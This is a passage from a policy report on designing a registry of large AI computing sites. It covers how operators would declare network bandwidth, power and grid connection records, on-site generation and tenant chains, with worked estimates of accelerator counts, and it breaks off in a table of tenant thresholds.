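Microsoft writes that each rack provides "1.8 TB of GPU-to-GPU bandwidth", which omits "per second" and could mean that the rack's 72 accelerators share it. Nvidia's specifications give 1.8 terabytes per second for each accelerator, counting both directions. That is 14,400 Gbit/s, or 7,200 each way. A registry form should specify gigabits per second, per accelerator, in one direction, or operators will file figures that differ by a factor of 16 for the same hardware.

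The long-distance network has a high total capacity but little for each accelerator. If all of that capacity ran between two sites, it could serve only 500 accelerators at 800 Gbit/s each. Distance also adds delay. Fairwater's sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about 700 miles apart, and light takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to travel between them through fiber. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99 percent of messages inside one of Meta's buildings arrive within 40 microseconds, which is 1/140 of that time.

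### What the operator would declare

A few figures would describe most networks. The example below is an invented site with Blackwell racks.

| Field | Example | Use to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Accelerators per tightly linked group** | 72 | How large a model one group can hold |
| **Bandwidth per accelerator** | 7,200 Gbit/s within the group, 800 outside it | Whether groups can train together efficiently |
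| **Largest set joined at full speed** | 24,000 | Size of the best-connected cluster |
| **Reduction beyond that set** | 1:4 | Whether several such sets could still train together |
| **Links to other sites** | Site B, 40 miles away, 20,000 Gbit/s | Which declarations to read together |

"Full speed" means that every accelerator in the set can send data to the others at its maximum rate at the same time. Building such a network for a whole site is expensive, so engineers often install less capacity between large groups. At a reduction of 1:4, the links between groups can carry a quarter of what the accelerators could send.

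The size of the largest group of chips connected at full speed can be misleading by itself. In the cluster where Meta trained Llama 3, H100s had full-speed connections only within groups of 3,072, and bandwidth between groups was reduced by a ratio of 1:7. Meta still trained on 16,384 H100s at once. A declaration that gave only the full-speed group size would have understated the number Meta could use together by a factor of about five.

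The form should also define a tightly linked group by the speed of its links rather than by rack. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Maia 300 accelerators use one Ethernet network within and between racks. Microsoft plans to use Maia mainly to serve its own products, so an elaborate network doesn't prove that a site trains models.

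### The connection tests of 2023 and 2024

Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) treated machines as one cluster if networking of over 100 Gbit/s "transitively connected" them. If one fast cable joins machine A to B and another joins B to C, data can travel from A to C through B, so all three belong to the same cluster even though no cable runs directly from A to C. Without the word "transitively", an operator could claim that A and C were unconnected. Almost no large cluster would then qualify, because operators don't run a cable between every pair of 100,000 machines.

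The test depends on the speed of the links but not on how many accelerators share them. Two halls with 60,000 H100s each would count as one cluster if a single 400 Gbit/s cable joined them. That cable would provide only about 7 Mbit/s for each accelerator in one hall. A typical home connection uploads at about 60 Mbit/s, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*.

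In its 2024 proposal, BIS kept the word "transitively", raised the speed threshold to 300 Gbit/s and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. It gave no reason for either change in the Federal Register notice. Servers with Nvidia's older A100 typically have 200 Gbit/s connections and H100 servers have 400 Gbit/s ones, so the new threshold falls between the two generations. Neither text specifies whether the threshold applies to one connection or to the whole server. An A100 server with eight 200 Gbit/s connections can send 1,600 Gbit/s in total, so it would exceed the threshold only if the whole server is measured.

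The table applies both tests to 120,000 H100s, measuring single connections and using 16-bit precision. At that precision, 120,000 H100s exceed the computing threshold but 60,000 do not.

| How the operator wires 120,000 H100s | 2023 order (revoked) | 2024 proposal (never finalized) |
|---|---|---|
| One data center, 400 Gbit/s links throughout | Reportable | Reportable |
| One data center, 200 Gbit/s links throughout | Reportable | Not reportable |
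| One data center, two halves with no fast link between them | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| One data center, two halves with a single 400 Gbit/s link | Reportable | Reportable |
| Two data centers with 60,000 each and many 400 Gbit/s links | Not reportable | Probably reportable |

The last answer is only "probably" because the proposed regulation refers to "data center networking", and an operator could argue that this term doesn't cover fiber between cities.

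The single-data-center condition also weakened the order's directive that the Commerce Department propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers. The order's interim definition covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in one data center, so it would not have covered a run that a foreign customer split between two data centers.

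### Training across several sites

Large developers already train across buildings. Google trained Gemini Ultra across several data centers in 2023. Meta trained Llama 3 in one building, but Li and colleagues report that Meta used more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings for Llama 4. Bandwidth was reduced between buildings by a ratio of about 1:3 to 1:8. Meta's engineers assigned data parallelism to those links because accelerators can exchange weights and averaged changes to them while computing. Only 11.3 percent of the traffic crossed between buildings.

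Microsoft wants to do this over much longer distances. In November 2025 it announced that it had linked its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta into what GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* describes as a network meant to work as a unified system. The Atlanta site had begun operating the month before, according to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported that the company finished its first Wisconsin data center only in June 2026. The November announcement did not name any model trained across both sites, so it is stronger evidence of Microsoft's plans than of any completed training run.

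Other researchers are trying to train models over slower links. In Google's DiLoCo method, each site trains a full copy of the model independently for a number of steps. The sites then combine their weight changes and continue from the updated model. Exchanging updates every 24 steps instead of every step reduces the data sent to about a twenty-fourth. Compressing each number from 16 bits to 4 reduces it by another factor of four.

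In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested a form of distributed training in which the other groups of accelerators keep working when one slows down or fails. With eight groups, a model with 5 billion parameters (weights) scored an average of 69.8 on text tests, against 70.1 with conventional training, and needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that a 12-billion-parameter model was trained across four American regions with links of only 2 to 5 Gbit/s, at least 60 times slower than the 2024 threshold.

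Leading models are far larger than that. At 4 bits per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up 4 trillion bits, which a 5 Gbit/s link could carry in about 13 minutes. The link could support an exchange every quarter of an hour, but Google's tests don't show whether a model that large would still train well. Douillard and colleagues are optimistic, because their method performed better relative to conventional training as models grew.

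Training over fast links is still cheaper and more efficient. *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, points out that distance makes training less efficient. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* finds it technically feasible to run a 10-gigawatt training job across 23 sites joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber, though only a very rich company could build such a system. Epoch AI doesn't expect loose groups of volunteers on the internet to gather as much computing power as leading developers this decade. The most likely long-distance training runs are therefore those of companies a registry would already cover.

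### Sites that work together

Suppose five sites have 40,000 H100s each. At 16-bit precision, none reaches the 2024 computing threshold, but together they have about twice the required computing power. If one operator runs all five, a threshold based on the operator's total would cover them. If five operators each run one site and rent it to the same developer, officials would see five clusters below the threshold unless the declarations also showed the links between them.

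Each operator should therefore declare the site at the other end of every fast link, the link's capacity, and the company that controls it. The operator at the other end would declare the same link, so officials could compare the two entries. Construction permits would not reliably reveal new links, because the United States has large amounts of unused "dark" fiber that an operator could lease and put into use by installing equipment at each end. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites an analysis suggesting that large cloud companies could use this fiber for training across sites.

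No speed threshold would catch every training run. If operators had to declare every 2 Gbit/s link, the registry would fill with ordinary business internet connections, most of them unrelated to training. A threshold of about 100 Gbit/s per link would keep the list short and cover the networks that large companies are building now. To find a training run on slower links, officials would need to know that one developer was renting at several sites.

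Such a run could also change size from hour to hour. Douillard and colleagues started with four groups of accelerators and added up to twelve more at intervals, imitating capacity that is free only at certain times of day. The run finished in 62 percent of the usual time. They also combined two generations of TPUs in one run, so sites with different accelerators may still be working together.

### Networks that software can rearrange

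A network diagram can go out of date without anyone moving a cable. Some data centers use optical circuit switches, in which software tilts tiny mirrors to direct light from one fiber into another. Google uses these switches to connect blocks of 64 TPU v4 accelerators into groups of up to 4,096 accelerators. The switches can rearrange the connections among blocks in about ten seconds.

Meta's researchers used optical equipment to vary the connections between clusters of H100s on a test network. Two of the clusters had 48 links between them, with a reduction of 1:1.33. The researchers increased the reduction to 1:16 by taking 44 of those links out of use. An operator could do the same the day before filing a declaration and restore the links the day after.

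An operator with optical switches between two halls of 60,000 accelerators could truthfully declare two clusters and join them the next day. The form could therefore ask for the largest cluster the operator could form with the equipment already installed. That figure would overstate the cluster size at a site that deliberately keeps two tenants apart, so operators should also be able to declare their usual arrangement. Officials would need an update only when new equipment raised the maximum, not each time software moved a connection.

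### Trade secrets

Operators could reasonably object to filing a full network diagram, because it would help competitors copy their designs and show saboteurs which cables to cut. Any company with enough money can buy Nvidia's accelerators, but one with a better network gets more computing out of them. Microsoft, for example, developed its own operating system for its switches and built its Fairwater data center on two stories to shorten the cables.

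A few summary figures would reveal much less. Microsoft has published the size of its groups of chips and the bandwidth within and between racks, and Meta's researchers have published how much bandwidth is reduced between its buildings. The size of the largest set of chips connected at full speed and the capacity of links to other sites are more sensitive, because a competitor could use them to estimate how large a model the company plans to train. Those two figures belong in the restricted part of a registry.

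Officials could not tell from a summary whether the operator had calculated it correctly. The operator could keep a dated diagram and its calculations at the site, where an inspector could read them without taking a copy.

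## Power supply and grid connection records

An operator can't draw 1,000 megawatts from the grid without telling a utility. The utility records the site's power needs when it plans the lines, builds the substation and sends the bills. Because the utility's own money is at stake, these records are some of the best figures that don't come from the operator. But they measure electricity, and converting that into a number of accelerators takes assumptions that can change the answer by a factor of two or more.

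### From the first request to the electricity bill

The first record is the connection request, in which a developer names a location, an amount of power and a start date. The utility then studies whether its lines can carry the extra load and lists the equipment it would have to build. If the project goes ahead, the two sign an agreement that sets the most power the site may draw, often with a schedule for raising it year by year. The utility switches on the connection, usually in stages. Its meters then record the site's power use, typically every 15 minutes.

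People call several of these figures the site's "capacity". The table shows how much they can differ at a hypothetical site that is still growing. The third column assumes 2.16 kilowatts for each accelerator, including its share of the power used by everything else on the site.

| Figure | Example | Accelerators it implies | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Requested power** | 1,000 MW | 463,000 | Connection request |
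| **Contracted power** | 800 MW | 370,000 | Signed agreement |
| **Energized capacity** | 400 MW | 185,000 | Utility's record of equipment in service |
| **Connected load** | 300 MW | 139,000 | Operator's equipment list |
| **Highest metered draw** | 240 MW | 111,000 | Utility's meter |

Connected load is the most power that the equipment on the site could draw, so it gives the best estimate of what the operator has installed, about 139,000 accelerators. Officials who relied on the connection request would estimate more than three times as many. Meter readings would give too low an estimate, because the accelerators rarely all run at full power at once.

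The operator would file all five figures, each with a date, and give the utility, the substation and the account number of every meter. Officials could then ask the utility for the same figures and know that both sets covered the same site. Mark Warner's energy disclosure bill would let officials request such figures from utilities.

The larger figures are still useful for anticipating growth. The operator in the example has already contracted for 800 megawatts, so it could more than double the site's power use without a new contract. A regulator that saw only the meter readings would not learn of the expansion until the new machines were running.

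### Converting megawatts into accelerators

The estimate takes two divisions:

accelerators = site power ÷ PUE ÷ power per accelerator

Dividing by PUE removes cooling, lighting and electrical losses, which leaves the power for the computing equipment. The last term has to include each accelerator's share of the server and the network as well as the chip itself. For a site with 1,000 megawatts, a PUE of 1.2 and 1.8 kilowatts per accelerator,

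1,000 MW ÷ 1.2 ≈ 833 MW and 833,000 kW ÷ 1.8 kW ≈ 463,000

so the site could run about 463,000 accelerators.

The figure of 1.8 kilowatts suits Nvidia's Blackwell racks. Nvidia rates its 72-accelerator rack at about 120 kilowatts, and Hewlett Packard Enterprise lists 132 kilowatts for its version. That is 1.67 to 1.83 kilowatts per accelerator, excluding any switches outside the rack. Older machines need less, such as Nvidia's DGX H100 server, which draws up to 10.2 kilowatts with eight accelerators, or about 1.3 kilowatts each. Dividing an H100 site's power by the chip's own 700-watt rating instead would nearly double the estimated number of accelerators.

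PUE varies just as widely. Google reported an average of 1.09 across its data centers for 2024, while the average in the Uptime Institute's annual industry survey was 1.56. Such surveys include many small and old buildings, so a new AI campus should be closer to Google's figure.

The next table gives the result for 1,000 megawatts with different inputs. The 2.5 kilowatts in the last column is an assumption about later accelerators that pack more silicon into each package.

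| PUE | 1.3 kW each | 1.8 kW each | 2.5 kW each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.1** | 699,000 | 505,000 | 364,000 |
| **1.2** | 641,000 | 463,000 | 333,000 |
| **1.5** | 513,000 | 370,000 | 267,000 |

The highest estimate is 2.6 times the lowest. Most of that range comes from not knowing which accelerators the site holds, which a declared inventory would show. If the accelerators are known to be Blackwells, changing the assumed PUE from 1.1 to 1.5 changes the estimate by about a quarter.

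Operators usually publish PUE as an annual average, but utilities size grid connections for peak demand. A site with an annual PUE of 1.2 might reach 1.35 on a hot afternoon, when its chillers are working hardest. At that peak PUE, a 1,000-megawatt connection can support about 412,000 accelerators, rather than the 463,000 implied by the annual average. The form should therefore ask for PUE at peak demand as well as the annual average.

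PUE also depends on where the operator puts its meters. Fans inside a server count as computing equipment, but fans in the wall count as cooling, so two buildings that use the same total power for the same work can report different ratios. A declaration could include the measurements of total power and computing equipment power, with a sketch showing where the operator took them.

### Where the estimate goes wrong

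Many sites hold equipment other than accelerators. A cloud company may put AI racks in two halls and ordinary servers and storage in the other six. If ordinary equipment uses 40 percent of the electricity that reaches computing equipment at the 1,000-megawatt site, the estimate falls from 463,000 accelerators to 278,000, and the utility's bill would not show the difference.

Grid operators have started to deal with a simpler version of this problem, separating data centers from factories. MISO, which runs the grid in much of the central United States, proposed to define a large load as one above 50 megawatts. A computational load would be a large load with at least 25 megawatts of demand from information technology (Howland, 2026, *Large loads face reliability requirements under MISO proposal*). A site would have to state that demand separately to show whether it counted as a computational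 load. The figure would be valuable to a registry, but it would not distinguish a bank's servers from an AI cluster.

Substation readings and feed capacities can both overstate a data center's demand. If one substation feeds a data center that draws 120 megawatts and a steel mill that draws 60, a reading taken there shows 180. An operator that wants protection against a failed line may also pay for two 300-megawatt feeds to a site that needs only 300, and adding the feeds together would count the site twice. The operator should declare which meters serve which halls and whether each feed is a main supply or a spare.

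Unused grid capacity is harder to interpret. An operator may reserve power years before it can get the accelerators, since a new substation can take longer to build than a data hall. It may also keep the reservation to block a competitor from getting the power. It should attach the grid connection agreement's year-by-year schedule, which helps distinguish planned expansion from capacity the operator has no plans to use.

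Newer accelerators get more computing power from the same electricity, which the table above does not show. At a PUE of 1.2, 1,000 megawatts can run 641,000 H100s, which perform about 6.3 × 10^20 operations per second at 16-bit precision. The same electricity can run only 463,000 Blackwells, but they perform about 1.1 × 10^21. An operator could therefore replace every machine on a site and gain roughly 70 percent more computing power while using the same amount of electricity. A fixed threshold in megawatts would allow more computing power below it each year, so it would need regular revision, as would a threshold in operations per second, though for a different reason.

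### Duplicate requests and the Texas rules

Texas is the clearest example of how much connection requests can overstate future demand. In June 2026 the state's main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), was tracking more than 438 gigawatts of requests from large customers, nearly 90 percent of it for data centers, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. The data center share would be enough for roughly 180 million accelerators at 2.16 kilowatts each. It is also about five times the load that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's reliability rules, expects from all American data centers by the end of 2027. The requests cover a longer period, with most of the projects due to operate by 2030, but ERCOT warns that not all of them will go ahead. Mondaq's *Senate Bill 6 Reforms Interconnection and Co-Location Rules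 for Data Centers* gives one reason, which is that developers still comparing locations commonly file a request at each.

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025), in force since June 2025, is meant to shorten the list of connection requests. It directs the state's Public Utility Commission to set connection standards for any new or expanded site above 75 megawatts, a threshold the commission may lower. Customers must tell the utility whether they are pursuing a similar request elsewhere in Texas that could lead them to change, delay or withdraw this one. They must also show that they own, lease or have another legal interest in the land, pay at least $100,000 for the first study, and put up money toward the new lines.

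The requirement to disclose duplicate requests covers only those "in this state", so a developer choosing between Texas and Oklahoma has nothing to report. The developer may also withhold or anonymize competitively sensitive details, which could leave the utility knowing that a duplicate request exists but unable to identify it. The payments may do more to discourage speculative requests, since a developer with five candidate sites would pay five times. A federal registry could ask each developer for a full list of its pending requests nationwide and keep the list confidential.

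The act tells the commission to write these duties into standards, so how far they apply in practice depends on the commission. Boldt reports in *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* that the commission voted on March 12, 2026 to publish a draft rule that does this. In June it separately approved a process in which ERCOT studies projects of at least 75 megawatts in batches, starting with "Batch Zero", instead of one at a time. ERCOT expects to publish the transmission plan for Batch Zero in the fall of 2027. Applicants have to show that their projects have reached a certain maturity to join a batch, so a place in one is better evidence of a real site than a place on the 438-gigawatt list.

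Little of this will reach the public. Utilities may share a customer's disclosures about duplicate requests only with the commission and ERCOT, and the state's public records law exempts customer-specific information that ERCOT obtains for transmission planning. A federal registry would need either Texas's cooperation or its own legal right to the data.

### NERC's registration of computational loads

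Grid engineers are likely to produce the nearest thing to a national register of large data centers. Meier (2026), in *NERC Computational Load Update*, reports that data centers in the utility Dominion's territory cut their demand by about 3.8 gigawatts on July 22, 2026, after a fault on its system, even though the fault cleared as expected. Data centers often respond to a dip in voltage by switching to batteries and generators. When many switch at once, power plants suddenly produce far more electricity than customers are using, which can destabilize the grid. Planners therefore want to know where these sites are and how their equipment will behave.

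According to Steptoe's *NERC Releases Proposed Registration Requirements for Computational Load Customers*, NERC's first draft, issued on April 1, 2026, would have required data centers and cryptocurrency mines to register as "computational load entities". It applied to those with at least 20 megawatts of demand, a connection of at least 60 kilovolts, and at least one megawatt of computing. After public comment, NERC (2026) issued a revision on August 19 with a higher threshold and separate registrations for owners and operators.

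| | Power | Voltage | Sites covered | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NERC, April draft** | 20 MW | 60 kV | At least 1 MW of computing | Replaced |
| **NERC, August draft** | 50 MW | 100 kV | Sites that mainly hold information technology | Proposed |
| **Texas** | 75 MW | None | Any large customer | In force |

*NERC Computational Load Standards* (Brinckman, 2026), a presentation by an engineer at the utility CenterPoint Energy, sets out the new registration criteria. They apply to the site's total connected load "from one or more points of connection", so an operator couldn't avoid registering by splitting a campus between two substations. That is an improvement on Greg Landsman's House bill, which would count only buildings behind the same connection. But the site has to be at a single location, and the definition doesn't specify how far apart its buildings can be.

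If each accelerator draws 1.8 kilowatts and the power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 1.2, the 50-megawatt threshold corresponds to about 23,000 accelerators. The April threshold would have corresponded to about 9,300.

The split between owners and operators helps answer who has to file, a question the Bureau of Industry and Security left open in 2024. A "computational load owner" owns and maintains the site, and a "computational load operator" runs it. At a leased campus these could be two companies, and both would register. A finance company that owned only the accelerators probably would not register, since it would own neither the buildings nor the electrical equipment. A tenant that rented computing time probably would not either.

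Brinckman also shows NERC's estimates of how much data center load each threshold would cover. NERC counted 41,827 megawatts of active load in the United States and expected another 37,675 by the end of 2027, for a total of 79,502. A threshold of 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts would cover 68,228 megawatts of that total, or 86 percent. A threshold of 75 megawatts would cover 63,960, or 80 percent.

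The percentages are correct but easy to misread. They are shares of electricity, and since large sites use most of the electricity, the share of data centers that would register is much smaller. Nearly half of the total also consists of load that didn't exist when NERC made the estimate. The 50-megawatt threshold misses 11,274 megawatts. If all of that were at sites already running, NERC would have captured only 73 percent of the load that was active at the time:

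(41,827 − 11,274) ÷ 41,827 ≈ 0.73

The true share is probably higher, because some of the planned sites will also be small. NERC based its totals on utility responses and a commercial database, neither of which separates AI clusters from other data centers. Coverage of AI clusters is likely above 86 percent because they tend to be large, but NERC's figures can't confirm that.

Three draft standards would then specify what the registered companies must report. According to Meier, owners would supply the amount or percentage of information technology on the site and its expected uses or behavior. The entry for expected uses could simply be "AI training", which planners want to know because a training run can make demand rise and fall sharply. Even that short answer would help a compute regulator distinguish clusters from ordinary servers. Owners would update the data at least every 13 months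 and after certain changes. They or their utilities would also install recorders at the main transformers to capture how the site behaves during a disturbance.

Transmission planners and grid operators receive this data because they need it to run simulations. None of it would go to a compute registry, and a new law would probably have to authorize any wider use. The standards also don't call for accelerator models, tenants or the owners behind a company.

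The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) has to approve NERC's standards before they bind anyone in the United States. In July, it ordered NERC to file the first standards by December 31 and said that it expected the registration criteria by the same date (*Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration*, 2026). The standards passed their final industry ballot in October, with the thresholds still at 50 megawatts and 100 kilovolts (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted a proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Brinckman's timetable had FERC approving the package in the first quarter of 2027, so no data center has to register as a computational load yet.

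### Other federal action

FERC has also taken up the rules for connecting large customers, but has not created a national record of those customers. In October 2025 the energy secretary asked it to consider reforms. On June 18, 2026 it ordered the six regional grid operators under its authority to justify their rules or propose better ones. The orders do not change any operator's rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. FERC did not impose the uniform national rules the Trump administration had suggested, according to the Washington Examiner's *Regulators order transmission rules overhaul to support data center boom*.

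Grid operators proposed sweeping changes to FERC in mid-November, according to *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026). PJM, whose territory runs from New Jersey to parts of Illinois and includes northern Virginia, proposed to study requests from large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). Other operators focused on flexible demand or on customers that bring their own power supply. If FERC accepts plans this different, the records in each region will differ too. A registry would do better to define its own fields, such as contracted power and energized capacity, than to copy each region's terms.

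The Energy Information Administration (EIA) could collect power data from every site on one form. After an earlier pilot, the agency announced new pilot surveys in 2026 covering Texas, Washington State and northern Virginia, with questions about servers and cooling as well as energy. However, these surveys are only meant to test the questions, and they leave out most of the country.

The agency has tried a fast mandatory survey of large computing sites once, in January 2024, when it used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. A mining company, Riot Platforms, and a Texas trade group sued, arguing that no emergency justified skipping the usual public comment. A federal judge temporarily blocked the survey within a month, and the agency agreed to destroy the answers it had already received. The dispute was about the procedure, not whether the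 government may ask such questions. A registry that Congress created by statute would be easier to defend in court than an agency's emergency survey.

### On-site and off-grid power

Operators that can't get a large enough connection quickly are installing their own gas turbines, engines, fuel cells and batteries. The utility's meter then shows only part of what the site uses. Total site power is

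grid power + on-site generation + battery discharge − battery charging − power exported

Suppose a site draws 150 megawatts from the grid while on-site turbines produce another 250. The total of 400 megawatts is enough for about 185,000 accelerators, but an official with only the utility's records would estimate 69,000. Those records also lead to an underestimate for a few hours whenever a site switches to backup generators, because its grid meter falls to zero while it keeps computing.

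The operator would therefore list each generator with its fuel, rated output and purpose, and give monthly production. Fuel bills offer a check on the last figure. A simple gas turbine burns about 10,000 British thermal units (Btu) of gas to make a kilowatt-hour, so 250 megawatts for a day takes

6,000,000 kWh × 10,000 Btu = 60 billion Btu

or about 58 million cubic feet of gas. An official could start from a gas bill for that amount and work back to 250 megawatts. A more efficient turbine, at 8,500 Btu, would have produced 294 megawatts from the same gas, so the official needs to know the model.

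Some on-site generation already appears in other records. Companies that own large generators may have to register with NERC as generator owners under criteria that predate the data center proposal (Henry and Quigley, 2026, *Texas RE Update*). For solar panels and batteries, the threshold can be as low as 20 megavolt-amperes, roughly 20 megawatts, at 60 kilovolts. The EIA collects an annual report on every grid-connected power plant of at least one megawatt.

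In Texas, large customers must also tell their utility about backup generators that can't export to the grid and can together serve at least half of the site's demand. The utility passes the information to ERCOT, which may have the site switch to those generators in an emergency. The record isn't a complete list of backup power because it leaves out sites whose generators cover less than half of their demand. Senate Bill 6 also requires notice before certain existing power plants supply a new large customer directly, behind the meter. The commission must post its decision on each arrangement online, apart from confidential details, which creates a rare public record of who is pairing a power plant with a data center.

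Most of these records, including every register of electricity customers, would omit a site with no grid connection, even a 1,000-megawatt campus built on a gas field. Such a site has no utility, connection request or meter readings. ERCOT told Utility Dive that truly islanded sites would generally fall outside its connection process, though they might still have to register with the state commission. NERC's definition covers only sites whose supply equipment connects to the main grid, and the EIA's plant survey has the same limit.

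Senator Tom Cotton's DATA Act, introduced in January 2026, would encourage off-grid projects by exempting new electricity suppliers from federal utility regulation if they stayed physically separate from the existing grid. Supporters see this as a way to build quickly without raising other customers' bills. Off-grid sites already lack grid records, and if the bill passed and many developers built off-grid, those records would cover a shrinking share of the largest clusters. A registry should apply to off-grid sites on the same terms as any other and require operators to meter their own generators.

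Air permits are the best substitute. Operators generally need one from a state or local agency to run large turbines or many diesel generators, and the application lists the machines, their size, their fuel and often the hours they may run. Agencies usually make these documents public. Virginia's environmental department lists the permits it has issued to data centers on its website.

A permit for backup generators gives a ceiling on a site's power if all the machines have backup. A data center with forty 3-megawatt generators has 120 megawatts of backup, which would support about 56,000 accelerators at 2.16 kilowatts each. But operators install spares. If this one bought four generators for every three it needed, the load is 90 megawatts and the estimate drops to about 42,000. The estimate would be too low for AI sites that leave some training machines without backup because an interrupted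 run can restart from a saved copy.

Permits may also be issued after equipment is already running. In Memphis the AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, began running gas turbines at its Colossus data center in 2024 without an air permit, on the view that temporary turbines didn't need one. Lawyers at the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs in the spring of 2025. A search of the permit files that spring would have found an application but no permit. The county health department issued a permit that July for 15 turbines with a combined output of 247 megawatts. In September 2025 the EPA made it easier to start work early by telling permitting agencies that developers may build the parts of a project that produce no emissions before they obtain a construction permit, so the data halls may be standing before the turbines have a permit.

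The operator should file its permit numbers with the list of generators, and declare any generator that runs without a permit, along with the exemption the operator relies on. An inspector could then compare the generators on site with the permits and see which ones to ask about.

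## Major tenants

The operator pays a site's electricity bill, but a tenant often decides what the accelerators do. One site could be training a new model for an AI developer while another, with the same chips, network and power supply, recommends products for an online store. The operator usually knows its own customers well but may know little about their customers.

### From the landlord to the end user

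Suppose a landlord rents a building with power and cooling to a cloud company. The cloud company fills the building with accelerators and rents them to an AI developer, which trains models on them and sells the public access to the models. Each company contracts with the next one in the chain and can see little beyond that contract.

| Company | What it knows | What only its customer knows |
|---|---|---|
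| **Landlord** | Who signed the lease, how much power each hall draws | How many accelerators are in the hall, who rents them |
| **Cloud company** | Who rents which machines and for how long, how busy the machines are | What code and data the machines run, whether the customer has rented some of them out again |
| **AI developer** | Which models it trains, who pays to use them | What people do with the models' answers |

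Either the landlord or the cloud company could be the operator. If the landlord runs the site and files the declaration, its contract is with the cloud company, which in turn has the contract with the developer.

Both the cloud company and the developer are tenants, because they rent space, machines or computing time. The developer's customers only pay for answers from a finished model, so they would not appear in the registry. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction and also argues that a company should not escape the rules by calling its computing internal. An operator that trains models on its own machines should therefore list itself as a tenant.

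### The Abilene campus

One of the world's largest AI campuses, in Abilene, Texas, has all of these layers. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the campus has the computing power of about 1,019,000 H100s, with 824 megawatts for the computing equipment alone.

Lancium found the land and arranged the power, and Crusoe took on construction, according to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Crusoe presumably also runs the buildings. Oracle owns the accelerators and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI. TechRepublic had expected the two companies to equip the site together, and a declaration would settle which of them owns the machines.

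If Crusoe filed the declaration for Abilene and the form covered only direct tenants, the entry would probably read "Oracle, 100 percent". That would be accurate, but it would omit OpenAI, which decides what the machines compute. The omission would do little harm at Abilene, where OpenAI's presence is widely known. At a less well-known campus, the landlord might not know the developer's name, and public documents might not include it. When Crusoe (2025) announced the second phase of a $15 billion joint venture to fund the Abilene campus, it named its two partners, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure, but neither Oracle nor OpenAI.

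The registry could have any tenant that rents out machines declare its own customers. Oracle, for example, should send this information directly to the registry, since it may not want its landlord to see the terms it gives OpenAI.

A tenant's share also changes as a site grows. On September 10, 2026, an Oracle executive told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings "to the customer", with 618 megawatts, or 75 percent of the campus's total capacity. A customer with a contract for the whole campus could have used only that 75 percent at the time. Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings were in service by early November.

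A site's tenant can change before any machines are installed. According to Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, the neighboring Abilene expansion was first planned for Oracle and OpenAI. Nvidia and Meta reportedly showed interest, and Microsoft eventually took the site. Land clearing began in November 2025, and Crusoe announced Microsoft's involvement in March 2026. A registry entry naming OpenAI when clearing began would have been wrong within five months, more than a year before the first building is due to open.

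### What a tenant entry would contain

The example below is an invented AI developer at an invented site with 400,000 H100s.

| Field | Example | Use to a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal name** | Larkspur Models, Inc., Delaware, with its registration number | Finding the same tenant at other sites |
| **Parent and its country** | Larkspur Holdings, Canada | Checking for foreign control |
| **Share of capacity** | 35,000 accelerators contracted, 28,000 delivered | How much the tenant can use now and later |
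| **Contract dates** | March 1, 2026 to February 28, 2029, with a two-year option | When the machines may change hands |
| **Type of service** | Whole servers for this tenant alone | Who can see what the machines are doing |
| **Right to sublet** | Yes, with the operator's consent | Whether to ask about further tenants |

Each entry should also name the company the tenant rents from. Otherwise an official might add Oracle's 100 percent share of the Abilene campus to OpenAI's 100 percent share and conclude that the campus is twice its real size.

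The type of service affects how precisely an operator can state a tenant's share. A tenant that rents space brings its own accelerators, so the operator may be able to give the share only in megawatts. A tenant that rents whole servers has a fixed number of accelerators. A tenant that buys computing time by the hour might use 2,000 accelerators on Monday and 20,000 on Tuesday, so the operator would have to report an average and a peak.

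The operator's answer about subletting describes what the contract allows, and the tenant may not follow the contract. A tenant with no right to sublet can still give another company the password to its account. The operator might never notice, but the declaration would at least record which company was responsible for the machines.

For the parent, the registry could apply the same ownership tests as it does to the site's owners.

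### Three ways to define a major tenant

A large cloud company has many thousands of customers, and a list of all of them would be long and mostly useless. The registry therefore needs a threshold. It could be a share of the site, such as 10 percent, or an absolute amount of computing power, such as 10,000 H100s. A third option is to cover any tenant that could train a large model, for example one able to perform 10^26 operations within 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. At 16-bit precision and 40 percent of full speed, that takes

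10^26 ÷ (0.40 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,500

H100s, joined by fast links.

Larkspur is tenant B in the table, which applies all three tests to the site's four tenants.

| Tenant | H100s | Share | 10 percent of the site | 10,000 H100s | Able to train a large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
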